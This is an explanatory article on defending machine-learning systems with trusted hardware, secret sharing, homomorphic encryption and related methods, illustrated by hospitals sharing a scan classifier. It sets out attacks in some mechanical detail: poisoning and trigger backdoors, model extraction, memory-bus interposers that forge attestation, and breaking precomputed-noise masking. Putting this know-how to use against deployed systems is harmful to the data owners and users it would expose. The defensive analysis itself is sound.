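# Defending machine-learning systems with cryptography, federated learning and differential privacy: which attacks they stop and which they do not

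## The attacks, and what a cryptographic guarantee covers

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques for training and running models on data that its holders cannot or will not reveal to one another. It draws on cryptography, processor hardware features and statistics. Some of these techniques also let a provider show that it ran the model it claims to have run.

A model here is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model on labelled examples, such as medical scans paired with doctors' diagnoses, measures the error and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. The changes computed from one batch of examples are called an update. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and study it for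 as long as they like.

Six techniques do most of the work:

- A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts code and data, keeps the machine's operator from reading what runs inside it and signs a statement of which code that is.
- Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.
- Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.
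- A zero-knowledge proof convinces a doubter that a statement is true, for instance that a certain model produced a certain answer, and reveals nothing else.
- Federated learning lets participants train a model together while each keeps its data and sends only updates to a server, which combines them.
- Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the distribution of a result.

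### Ten hospitals, a cloud and its customers

Suppose ten hospitals want a classifier that detects a disease in scans. No hospital has enough cases, and none is allowed to share patient records. They train the model together using federated learning, run it on machines rented from a cloud operator, and charge clinics for each prediction.

| Party | Holds | Wants | Could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
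| Each hospital | Its patient records; during training, a copy of the current weights | An accurate model, secrecy for its records, a share of the income | Other hospitals' records, through what it sees in training; the model, by sending false data or updates |
| Cloud operator | The machines that run the training server and the finished model | Rent, and perhaps the model or the data as well | Weights and scans in memory; updates as they arrive; the answers, by running an altered or cheaper model |
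| Paying customer | Its own scans and the answers it has bought | Correct answers, secrecy for its scans | The weights, through many queries; the training records, through the answers; single predictions, through manipulated scans |

The roles can overlap. A hospital can buy predictions under another name, and an employee of the cloud operator can pass what he sees to a customer.

### What the attacks aim at

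The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they aim to make a system unavailable, violate its integrity or compromise privacy. It also sorts attackers by what they control and know. A customer who can only send queries and read answers is a black-box attacker. A hospital that holds the weights but not the other hospitals' records is a gray-box attacker. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data.

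A model's secrecy can fail in two ways. An attacker may steal the weights by copying the file or reading them from memory. Or a customer may copy the model's weights or behaviour from its answers to chosen queries, which is called model extraction. This usually produces a different model that performs about as well. Vassilev and colleagues cover extraction at length, including through side channels such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions, but leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. A hospital that took its list of threats from their NIST report alone would overlook much of what a dishonest cloud operator can do.

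Secrecy of the data has more ways to fail, because a trained model carries traces of its examples.

- Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training data. One of the most common methods rests on the fact that training pushes down the error on training records: if the model's error on a record lies below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was a member. In a study of a rare disease, membership alone gives away a diagnosis.
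- Model inversion reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like, for example a typical diseased scan. It does not directly return an actual patient's scan. Other attacks do recover individual records, though one that Vassilev and colleagues describe assumes an attacker who already knows every other record in the training set.
- Property inference recovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with some sensitive attribute.
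- Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the update that a participant computed on them. The training server is best placed to try it. The NIST index of attacks has no entry under that name.

Attacks on integrity cause the model to make errors. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, which is inexpensive for a paying customer.

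Poisoning happens earlier, in training. A hospital can corrupt its data, most simply by flipping labels, or tamper with the update it sends. The aim may be to make the model worse overall, or to make it err only on a few chosen patients, which is harder to notice because overall accuracy barely changes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published attack of this kind, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class.

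The remaining attack on integrity requires no expertise in machine learning. Whoever runs the machine can replace the model or alter its weights, and the customer sees only an answer that looks like any other.

These attacks can also make one another easier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of how damage passes between data and models, reports that poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, and that a successful extraction helps an attacker carry out model inversion. The customer who has copied the hospitals' model can attack the copy with no query limit and no log. But in one study the survey cites, a planted backdoor made later extraction less effective.

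### Confidentiality, integrity and the adversary

Confidentiality means that nobody learns more about the data or the weights than the parties agreed to reveal. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues calls this "privacy", even when the secret is a company's model rather than personal data. Integrity has two senses, and confusing them leads to bad purchases. In cryptography, a result has integrity if it came from the agreed computation on the agreed inputs. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker violates integrity by forcing a model to perform against its intended purpose. A backdoored classifier that runs exactly as written has integrity in the cryptographic sense on every query, but lacks it in the NIST sense whenever the trigger appears.

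Any claim about either property holds only against a certain kind of adversary. A semi-honest adversary, such as a cloud administrator who reads the logs out of curiosity, follows the protocol but tries to learn more from what it sees. A malicious adversary may deviate in any way, including sending malformed messages, lying about results or stopping halfway. Corrupted parties may also collude by pooling what they know, so a protocol must state how many colluding parties it tolerates. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Secure Two-Party Protocols for a Class of Functions* (2025) states a typical assumption, that the adversary is semi-honest, has bounded computing power and corrupts at most one of the two parties, chosen in advance. If the two parties were the cloud operator and a hospital, the guarantee would no longer hold once they colluded or one of them ran modified software.

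Designers assume the weaker adversary largely to reduce overhead. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) measured MPC protocols across a range of benchmarks and name high overhead as one factor that limits their use, especially in the malicious setting. A buyer who reads "provably secure" should therefore first check which adversary the proof assumes.

### The ideal functionality

Most defences against evasion and poisoning lack proofs. Vassilev and colleagues note that people adopt many of them because they seem to work, and that new attacks may break them. They contrast this with cryptography, whose algorithms often come with information-theoretic proofs, which hold whatever computing power the attacker has. This contrast is slightly overstated, since many protocols, including the two-party one above, are secure only against an adversary with limited computing power. But a cryptographic protocol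 does come with a precise statement of what it protects.

That statement compares the protocol with an ideal functionality, an imagined party that everyone trusts completely. The ideal computation runs as follows.

1. The parties agree on a function and on who receives which output.
2. Each party sends its input privately to the trusted party. A corrupted party may send a different input or refuse to take part.
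3. The trusted party computes the function on what it received.
4. It returns the agreed outputs and reveals nothing else.

A protocol is secure if taking part in it gives an adversary no more than this imagined exchange would. The formal version, as in *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* (2018), says that for every adversary A against the real protocol π there is an efficient adversary S, the simulator, against the ideal computation of the function f, such that for all inputs x

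REAL(π, A, x) ≈ IDEAL(f, S, x).

Each side stands for the joint outputs of the honest parties and the adversary, and ≈ means that no efficient procedure can tell the two sides apart. A simpler condition is enough for semi-honest adversaries. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (2025) states it for coalitions, requiring that a simulator given only the coalition's own inputs and outputs can produce a convincing imitation of everything its members saw. The members then learn nothing from the transcript that they could not have worked out from those inputs and outputs.

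As a toy example, suppose the ten hospitals want their total number of patients with the disease, which they know is below 10,000. Hospital 1 has 120. It draws a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 7,310, adds its 120 and passes 7,430 to hospital 2. Hospital 2 adds its 85 and passes 7,515 to hospital 3, and so on round the ring. Any hospital whose sum reaches 10,000 subtracts 10,000 before passing it on. Hospital 10 passes its sum back to hospital 1, which subtracts the 7,310 (adding 10,000 if the result is negative) and announces the total.

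The number that reached hospital 3 was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, whatever the first two counts were, so a simulator can imitate it by drawing a number at random. The protocol is secure against a single semi-honest hospital, but not against two working together. Hospitals 2 and 4 can work out hospital 3's count by taking the difference between the number hospital 2 sent to hospital 3 and the number hospital 4 received from it. A trusted party would have told them only the total. A malicious hospital 1 can also look at the true total and then announce a false one, which the ideal rules out. With a trusted party, it could still lie about its own count, but only before it knew the result.

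Even in the ideal version, nine hospitals that collude can subtract their own counts from the total to get the tenth hospital's count. No protocol can prevent this, because the total is the output the hospitals agreed to compute.

The definition provides a test for any proposed defence, because an attack that would work against a perfectly trusted party also works against a perfect protocol. Such an attack uses only inputs that a participant may choose, which the protocol must accept, and outputs that the participant is due, which the protocol must deliver. An attack that needs anything more fails, provided that the protocol's assumptions hold and the software matches the proof.

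### Three attacks put to the test

The first attack is a cloud operator reading the memory of the rented machine. In the ideal version, the hospitals give the weights to the trusted party, a customer gives it a scan, and it sends the customer a diagnosis. The operator receives no output and has no memory to read. A protocol that matches this ideal stops the attack, and so does a TEE to the extent that its hardware matches it. The operator may still see how many queries arrive and when, because it carries the traffic. A careful designer lists this information as an output to the operator in the ideal version, so that the hospitals can decide whether to accept the leak.

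Even a perfect protocol lets a customer copy the model from its answers. The trusted party answers every query correctly, as agreed, and the customer trains a copy on the scans and the answers. Every step is legitimate, so the protocol permits it too. In *Private Machine Learning via Multi-Party Computation*, Schneider (2026) sees no need for protocols around very simple models, such as support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes by a boundary), because they "can be stolen easily". Schneider is right about the secrecy of the model but overlooks the customers' scans, which a protocol would still hide from the operator.

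The third attacker is a hospital that labels 200 diseased scans as healthy and submits them. The trusted party has never seen the patients and trains on what it receives. *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* describes this attack, called input substitution, as the only one possible in the ideal computation besides refusing to take part. Encrypting the labels does not stop the attack and can make it harder to detect, because nobody else can then inspect them.

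The hospitals can agree on a different function. They could have the trusted party reject any label without a pathologist's digital signature, limit the influence of any one hospital on the weights, or cap the number of queries per customer. A protocol will then compute the new function as faithfully as the old one, but its security proof does not show whether the change defeats the attack. A signature, for example, identifies who vouched for a label, but the label may still be wrong.

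Like extraction, membership inference by a customer needs only the model's answers, even if the model was trained under encryption. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model may leak its training data to anyone who can query it, even if cryptography kept that data confidential throughout training. They analyse privacy attacks on deployed models without regard to how the models were trained.

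## Running a model inside trusted hardware

A TEE keeps the hospitals' weights and the clinics' scans from the cloud operator. It slows computation only moderately, because the processor computes on unencrypted data and encrypts it only on its way to memory. Homomorphic encryption and MPC are much slower, with an overhead of two to four orders of magnitude according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026). With a TEE, however, the hospitals have to trust the chipmakers. They also need a way to check remotely that their model is going into a genuine TEE and not an ordinary server the operator controls.

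### From encrypted weights to a diagnosis

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a way to deploy a model when its owner does not trust the operator of the machine it runs on. If the hospitals were the owner, the deployment would work as follows.

1. The hospitals encrypt the file of weights and store it on the rented disks. They give the decryption key to a key broker, a server that releases keys only to machines that pass its checks. They must trust whoever runs the broker, so it should not be the cloud operator.
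2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's technology for this is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, starts in a confidential mode of its own. From here on the hospitals trust the chipmakers' hardware and firmware. The operator can still refuse to start the machine or switch it off, and NVIDIA lists such attacks among those its design does not cover.
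3. While the virtual machine boots, the hardware measures the firmware, which means that it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The firmware then measures the operating system. A measurement identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe, so the hospitals must trust the people who wrote and reviewed it.
4. The virtual machine asks for attestation. In Intel's design, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues set out in *ENCLAVEX* (2026), a separate program called the quoting enclave signs the measurements with an attestation key, and a chain of certificates leads from that key back to Intel. The GPU signs its own report. The hospitals now depend on the secrecy of these signing keys.
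5. The broker checks the evidence: the signatures, the certificate chains, whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, and whether the evidence is fresh. It also compares the measurements with a list of approved software, so whoever maintains that list can let in a bad version.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this particular launch of the virtual machine can open it, and sends it.
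7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over a link that both chips encrypt. Clinics send their scans over encrypted connections that end inside the virtual machine. Anyone with a legitimate way into that machine can now see everything.

The GPU's report goes to software inside the virtual machine, not directly to the hospitals. That software sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The software then uses an NVIDIA service to check for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The hospitals can therefore rely on the GPU's report only if they can trust the virtual machine that checks it.

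The last step of the list is easy to get wrong. Many clouds use Kubernetes to distribute programs across machines. According to Schambach and colleagues, a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary command and read sensitive data there. NVIDIA says that administrative debugging tools cannot expose the contents of a protected workload. Both claims can be true, because NVIDIA's design includes policies that restrict which requests the virtual machine accepts from the infrastructure. The hospitals should make sure that their approved software includes such a policy. Schambach and colleagues built a system in which the application itself must pass attestation before it receives any keys, and they disabled the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory.

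Clinics, for their part, have reason to check the attestation because they need to know that the hospitals' program does not store their scans. They can learn this from a hash only if someone they trust has examined the corresponding code.

#### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, has published an open standard for the checks in steps 5 and 6, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure they control. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the broker issues a single-use challenge. Attestation from the processor, and from the GPU if the builder requires it, must tie together that challenge, the measurement of the running workload and an encryption key created for the launch. This stops an attacker who intercepts the evidence from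 reusing it to obtain the weights' key on another machine. The builder can also withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. The downloadable demonstration, however, runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they cover only the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a buyer still has to test the actual hardware.

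### What it costs and who uses it

Schambach and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with Intel TDX, running Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine and a GPU in normal mode, the overhead was 35 to 63 percent in throughput and 11 to 38 percent in the time until the first token (a word or piece of a word) appeared. The throughput overhead tended to shrink when the GPU processed more requests at once, and the first-token overhead shrank with longer inputs. Encryption slows the traffic between processor and GPU but not the arithmetic on the GPU, so the relative slowdown is smaller when the GPU computes more for each transfer.

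These are partly vendor figures. Two of the four authors belong to Scontain, the company behind the software they add to the virtual machine, and a third works for the cloud provider STACKIT. They also describe their system's overhead as negligible, which is true only compared with a virtual machine that is already confidential. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites 10 to 20 percent added latency for confidential computing in general. The workload may explain the difference. Neither figure is for a classifier that receives a large scan and returns a few numbers, so the hospitals would have to measure their own model.

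Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in tests by Schambach and colleagues, who ran the verifier on the same host to avoid network delay. Because the machine was a pre-production model, they also skipped Intel's explicit verification of the signed evidence and ignored GPU measurements their tool did not recognise. A production system might take longer, but a few extra seconds would hardly matter because it needs the key only when it starts.

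Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, its service for running models on hardware-protected servers, in 2024. In 2025, Google followed with Private AI Compute and Meta with Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Anthropic published a design for confidential inference. Wider use is hard to gauge. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC in which 75 percent of more than 600 IT leaders said their organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 percent had it in production and the rest of the adopters were testing it. Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without it.

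### Why deterministic memory encryption leaks

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption in Intel and AMD server processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its slot that lets an attacker observe or alter the encrypted traffic. Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring equipment, summarises the first two. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the traffic, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters it. The equipment cost between $50 and $1,000, and both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

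The third attack works on DDR5 memory, which current server processors use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated it on Intel and AMD systems in *TEE.fail*, using an interposer that cost under $1,000 and could be built with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

This works without breaking the cipher because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produce the same ciphertext. Suppose the hospitals' program writes each diagnosis, "healthy" or "diseased", to the same place in memory. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic sees one ciphertext for the first patient, a different one for the second, and the first one again for the third and fourth. He cannot read either ciphertext, but he knows that patients 1, 3 and 4 received the same diagnosis. If he submitted patient 1's scan himself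 and got "healthy", he also knows that patients 3 and 4 were diagnosed as healthy and patient 2 as diseased.

Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way. A program that signs a message uses its secret key in small pieces, and each piece can determine which of a few stored values the program reads next. An observer who recognises the encrypted values can work out the pieces. Mixing a new value into the encryption at every write would prevent this, because the same data would be encrypted differently each time. SGX, Intel's older TEE for personal computers, had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers, and has told them that no update can change the encryption on existing processors.

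The researchers took the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys from the Intel machines. These machines were fully updated and had Intel's best security status. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a report for any software and make it appear to come from a genuine TEE. A key broker that checked the signature, certificates and measurement would find them all valid and send the weights to an unprotected machine.

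An attacker who can forge processor attestation can also undermine GPU attestation without extracting a key from the GPU. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. An attacker who controls that machine also controls the software that checks the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a valid attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and ran the workload on an unprotected GPU.

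Better protection of the attestation keys would not be enough. In a separate test, the researchers extracted an application's private key from an Intel enclave without using the stolen attestation key. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted a signing key from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides the ciphertext from the operator's software, but not from a device on the memory bus.

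### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say they never promised protection against this attack. Intel confirms in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack works on several generations of its Xeon processors, and says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

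Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects this reply, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, commenting on the post, answers that the main benefits of a TEE are protecting against malicious software on the same machine and proving which code is running. He says complete physical protection would need the tamper-resistant casing of a hardware security module, a specialised device for storing keys.

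Stubbs describes the products accurately, but many customers believe they are buying what Schneier describes. An expert quoted in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says that customers who install such hardware on their own premises may not realise that its protection does not cover physical attacks. Even specialists can overlook this limit. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks their system is designed to withstand, yet the system relies on Intel TDX, whose memory encryption Chuang and colleagues defeated by memory probing.

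How much the exclusion matters depends on where the machine is. TEE.fail requires an attacker to insert hardware into the server and control its operating system. In a reputable data centre, few people can do both. Network intruders and remote administrators cannot reach the memory slots, so a TEE still protects the hospitals against them, as well as against other tenants on the same machine. It does not protect the hospitals against a cloud company that decides, or is forced by a court or a government, to attack its own customer. Their only protections in that case are contracts, audits and the company's reputation, which they would also have without a TEE.

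The situation is worse if a clinic insists on running the classifier on its own server, because the clinic then owns the hardware, controls the operating system and can take as long as it likes to extract the weights. If the weights are worth much more than $1,000, the TEE is a poor reason to hand them over. OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest for this kind of customer, so the standard is most useful in the setting where the hardware it relies on gives the least protection.

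A secure data centre doesn't prevent forged attestation either, because an attacker can steal a key from a machine he owns and use it to sign reports that seem to come from anywhere. A broker that accepts every genuine Intel processor therefore trusts every owner of one. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies, which some blockchain operators are already introducing. One is to verify that the machine is in a secure cloud facility. The other, which is stricter, is to release secrets only to individually approved processors whose locations are known. This keeps out keys stolen from any other machine, but it fails if someone gains physical access to an approved processor.

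GPU memory is another physical weak point. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls which software may read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt the contents, since encryption would slow down every access. Someone who managed to probe the memory could therefore copy the model's weights. Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, software that scatters and shuffles the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They describe its aim as making theft harder rather than keeping the weights secret.

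Other attacks need no physical access, so the vendors' reply does not apply to them. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host can use it to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and to forge its attestation, and that the attack succeeded every time. Guarding the data centre would not have stopped a dishonest administrator from using it. The hospitals should treat attestation as evidence only when the machine has no known flaws, and expect to learn of new flaws during the life of their service.

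### Shielding only part of the model

Confidential GPUs are fairly new, and many devices don't have one. On older hardware, running a whole model in the processor's TEE could make it about 50 times slower. Designers therefore kept a small part of the model in the TEE and ran the rest on an ordinary GPU that the attacker can observe.

The first versions hid only selected layers in the TEE. A layer is one stage of a model's computation, with its own table of weights. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five such designs against an attacker who had a similar public model to start from and could make a limited number of queries. The attacker's stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE hid the whole model. With no protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so the designs gave up most of the TEE's benefit. The owner had trained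 the complete model on private data before dividing it, which left traces of that data in every part. Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the model before this training, so that the GPU runs a public model and the TEE holds small additional parts that the owner trains on private data.

Later designs hide the data that pass through the GPU behind random numbers. Suppose a layer has to multiply its input *a* by its table of weights *W*. The TEE draws a random mask *m* and sends *a* + *m* to the GPU, which returns

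(*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*.

The TEE subtracts *mW* to get the correct result. If every mask is new and completely random, the GPU's operator learns nothing about *a*, just as hospital 2 learned nothing from the first number in the ring of sums. But computing *mW* for a new mask takes as much work as computing *aW*, so using the GPU would save the TEE no work. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this on the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. With new masks, the first token took 187 seconds to appear.

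The shortcut is to prepare a small number *K* of masks *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ in advance, together with their products *n*₁*W*, …, *n*ₖ*W*. For each input the TEE picks random coefficients and mixes the prepared masks:

*m* = α₁*n*₁ + … + αₖ*n*ₖ.

It can mix the stored products in the same proportions to get *mW* without a large multiplication. The first token then appeared after 3.6 seconds.

#### Why the shortcut fails

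The masks look random, but they can vary only in *K* independent directions. An example with three numbers and a single prepared mask shows the effect. Let the secret input be (5, 3, 4) and the prepared mask (1, 2, 0). Whatever random α the TEE picks, the GPU receives

(5 + α, 3 + 2α, 4).

The third number is not hidden. Twice the first number minus the second is always 7, because α cancels out. The attacker cannot recover the whole input, but he always gets two exact equations for its three unknown numbers.

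In the eight-billion-weight model, the masked input has 14,336 numbers. Saini and colleagues used *K* = 10, so the mask hides only 10 directions and leaves the other 14,326 exposed. An attacker who has seen slightly more than 10 masks can work out which directions they cover and filter out those directions. The attack fails with fewer than 10 masks and succeeds every time once the attacker knows all 10 directions.

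TransLinkGuard, one of the designs they attacked, also shuffles the weights into a secret order, without which the copy on the GPU is useless. Once the attacker has filtered out the noise, he can feed in inputs of his choice, see where each number ends up and reconstruct the order. Recovering the order for one layer took about 6.2 minutes on the eight-billion-weight model and about 101 minutes on a model with 405 billion weights. At 6.2 minutes per layer, a model with 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored exactly as well as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times as fast, since it no longer needed the TEE.

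The integrity checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP, fail for the same reason. To catch a GPU operator who returns false results, the TEE mixes in test inputs whose correct outputs it already knows. Computing those outputs must take little computation, so the TEE also makes the test inputs from a small prepared set. An attacker who has learned the directions of that set recognises every test, so he can compute the tests correctly and falsify the rest. In the hospitals' case, the operator could alter diagnoses and still pass all the checks.

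Preparing more masks doesn't help much, because the attack time grows only in proportion to their number, *K*, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for only about 56 masks per layer. Mixing a random subset of the masks each time only increases the number of samples the attacker needs.

Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the protocols, not products in use, and assumed that the TEE itself was perfect. Soter and TSQP use prepared sets of masks. Saini and colleagues argue that TransLinkGuard would also need them to run large models at a reasonable speed. A slow version with new masks would escape this attack, but buyers choose such a design for its speed, and the attack breaks the fast version.

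### What encrypted traffic gives away

Even a flawless TEE sends its answers over a network, where others can see the length and timing of the encrypted messages. This leak is serious for language models because most services send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text, but the length of each message still follows the length of the text in it. Both the message sizes and the pauses between messages therefore depend on what the model is writing.

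Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, identifies the topic of a user's question from such patterns. The attacker only needs to see the encrypted connection, as an internet provider can. The researchers trained classifiers on the traffic of 28 language models, and for many of these models the classifiers could pick out conversations on a sensitive topic from a large amount of unrelated traffic. Random padding, sending several tokens at once and adding dummy messages each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. Forough and colleagues also list leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem in confidential computing.

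The hospitals' classifier is easier to protect because it returns one of a few short answers. The service can pad every answer to the same length and send it after a fixed delay. Observers would still see how many scans a clinic sends and when, which might reveal an outbreak or a new screening programme. If the hospitals later add a language model that writes a report on each scan, the length of the report may reveal whether the scan showed anything abnormal.

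### Choosing a deployment

For a service in a rented cloud, protecting the whole model is better than protecting part of it. Current servers can hold large models entirely in protected memory, and a confidential GPU adds much less overhead than safe masking. A scan classifier may be small enough to run at an acceptable speed in the processor's TEE, without a GPU. Partial protection is worth considering only for devices without a confidential GPU. A buyer should then ask how often the design creates new masks, and reject any design that makes them by mixing a fixed set.

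The hospitals should also decide which sites they trust before choosing which chips to buy. If they trust a cloud company's buildings and staff but worry about intruders and individual administrators, a TEE with a list of approved processors fits well. If they distrust the company itself, they need a defence whose security does not depend on the machine's owner. If a clinic demands its own copy of the model, they can refuse, or set a price that assumes the clinic will eventually have the weights.

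The hospitals need to plan for revocation because, as Help Net Security notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether the rightful machine or a thief used the attestation key. A chipmaker can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft, and it may act slowly even when a flaw is public. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable SGX machines kept their trusted status in 2022 for months after researchers had disclosed the problem. The hospitals should therefore keep their own list of processors and software versions to refuse, rather than wait for Intel or AMD to update theirs.

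Revocation also protects weights less effectively than it protects scans. Once the broker refuses a machine, clinics can keep further scans safe by not sending them to it, but an attacker who has already decrypted the weights keeps them. The hospitals can limit the loss by encrypting each new version of the model under a new key, so that a machine they no longer trust cannot decrypt it.

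## Computing on encrypted inputs and weights

Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption need no trusted hardware. The machines doing the computation handle only random-looking numbers, so an operator who reads their memory learns nothing from it. Both methods are slower than computing on unencrypted data, and they protect against less than many buyers expect.

### Secret sharing

Suppose the hospitals rent servers from two rival cloud companies, A and B. To hide a number from both, they give A a random number and give B the number that must be added to it to get the original. This example uses arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. To share 7, the hospitals might give A 60 and B 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps to 7. Either share alone could come from any number from 0 to 100.

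Adding two shared numbers is easy, since each company adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder because the product mixes A's shares with B's. The usual solution is a precomputed triple: two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, which the companies receive as shares in advance. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal to each other only the differences α = *x* − *a* and β = *y* − *b*. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, give the formula for the rest:

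*xy* = *c* + α*b* + β*a* + αβ.

It follows from writing *x* as *a* + α and *y* as *b* + β. Suppose *x* = 7 is a value from a scan, *y* = 5 is a weight, and the triple is (3, 2, 6).

| Number | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| *y* | 5 | 90 | 16 |
| *a* | 3 | 50 | 54 |
| *b* | 2 | 20 | 83 |
| *c* | 6 | 77 | 30 |

1. A subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x* and gets 10. B does the same and gets −6, which wraps to 95. They exchange the results and add them: α = 105, which wraps to 4.
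2. In the same way they find β = 70 + 34 = 104, which wraps to 3.
3. A computes 77 + 4·20 + 3·50 + 4·3 = 319, which wraps to 16. B computes 30 + 4·83 + 3·54 = 524, which wraps to 19. Only A adds the last term, αβ, because it must enter the sum once.
4. The new shares add up to 16 + 19 = 35, the product of 7 and 5. With the values in place of the shares, the formula gives 6 + 4·2 + 3·3 + 4·3 = 35.

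Both companies have now seen the differences 4 and 3. They learn nothing about *x* and *y* from these, because the random *a* and *b* mask them. But each triple is safe to use only once. If the companies used *a* = 3 again for another scan value, they could work out from the two differences how far apart the scan values are. If A and B pool their shares, they can recover all the secret values.

Real systems use a much larger modulus and store fractions as scaled whole numbers. Every multiplication that depends on an earlier one requires another round of messages. Each comparison takes several rounds, and a classifier needs many comparisons, for example to compute the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. These rounds are quick between two servers in the same building but cause long delays when the servers are far apart.

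### Homomorphic encryption with CKKS

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. A clinic encrypts a scan with its own key, the server computes on the ciphertext, and the clinic decrypts the result. Systems for language models mostly use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song.

One CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers in separate slots, 32,768 of them at a typical setting. An addition or multiplication acts on all slots at once. To combine numbers from different slots, the server rotates the list. For example, to add up (1, 2, 3, 4), it rotates the list by two places and adds the result to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates that list by one place and adds again, which gives 10 in every slot.

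A CKKS ciphertext allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before it must be refreshed. CKKS stores 1.5 as a whole number at some scale, say 1,500 at a scale of 1,000. Multiplying by 2, stored as 2,000, gives 3,000,000, so the server divides by 1,000 to get 3,000, which stands for 3. Each division also removes part of the ciphertext's modulus, the large number at which its arithmetic wraps around. The number of divisions left is the ciphertext's level. At level zero, the server cannot multiply again until it refreshes the ciphertext by bootstrapping, a slow computation that restores the levels without decrypting the data but adds some error of its own.

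#### Turning softmax into a polynomial

With additions and multiplications alone, the server can only compute polynomials, and softmax is not a polynomial. Language models use softmax to turn a list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1, by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. The server therefore has to replace both the exponential and the division with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range of inputs. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, which means more multiplications.

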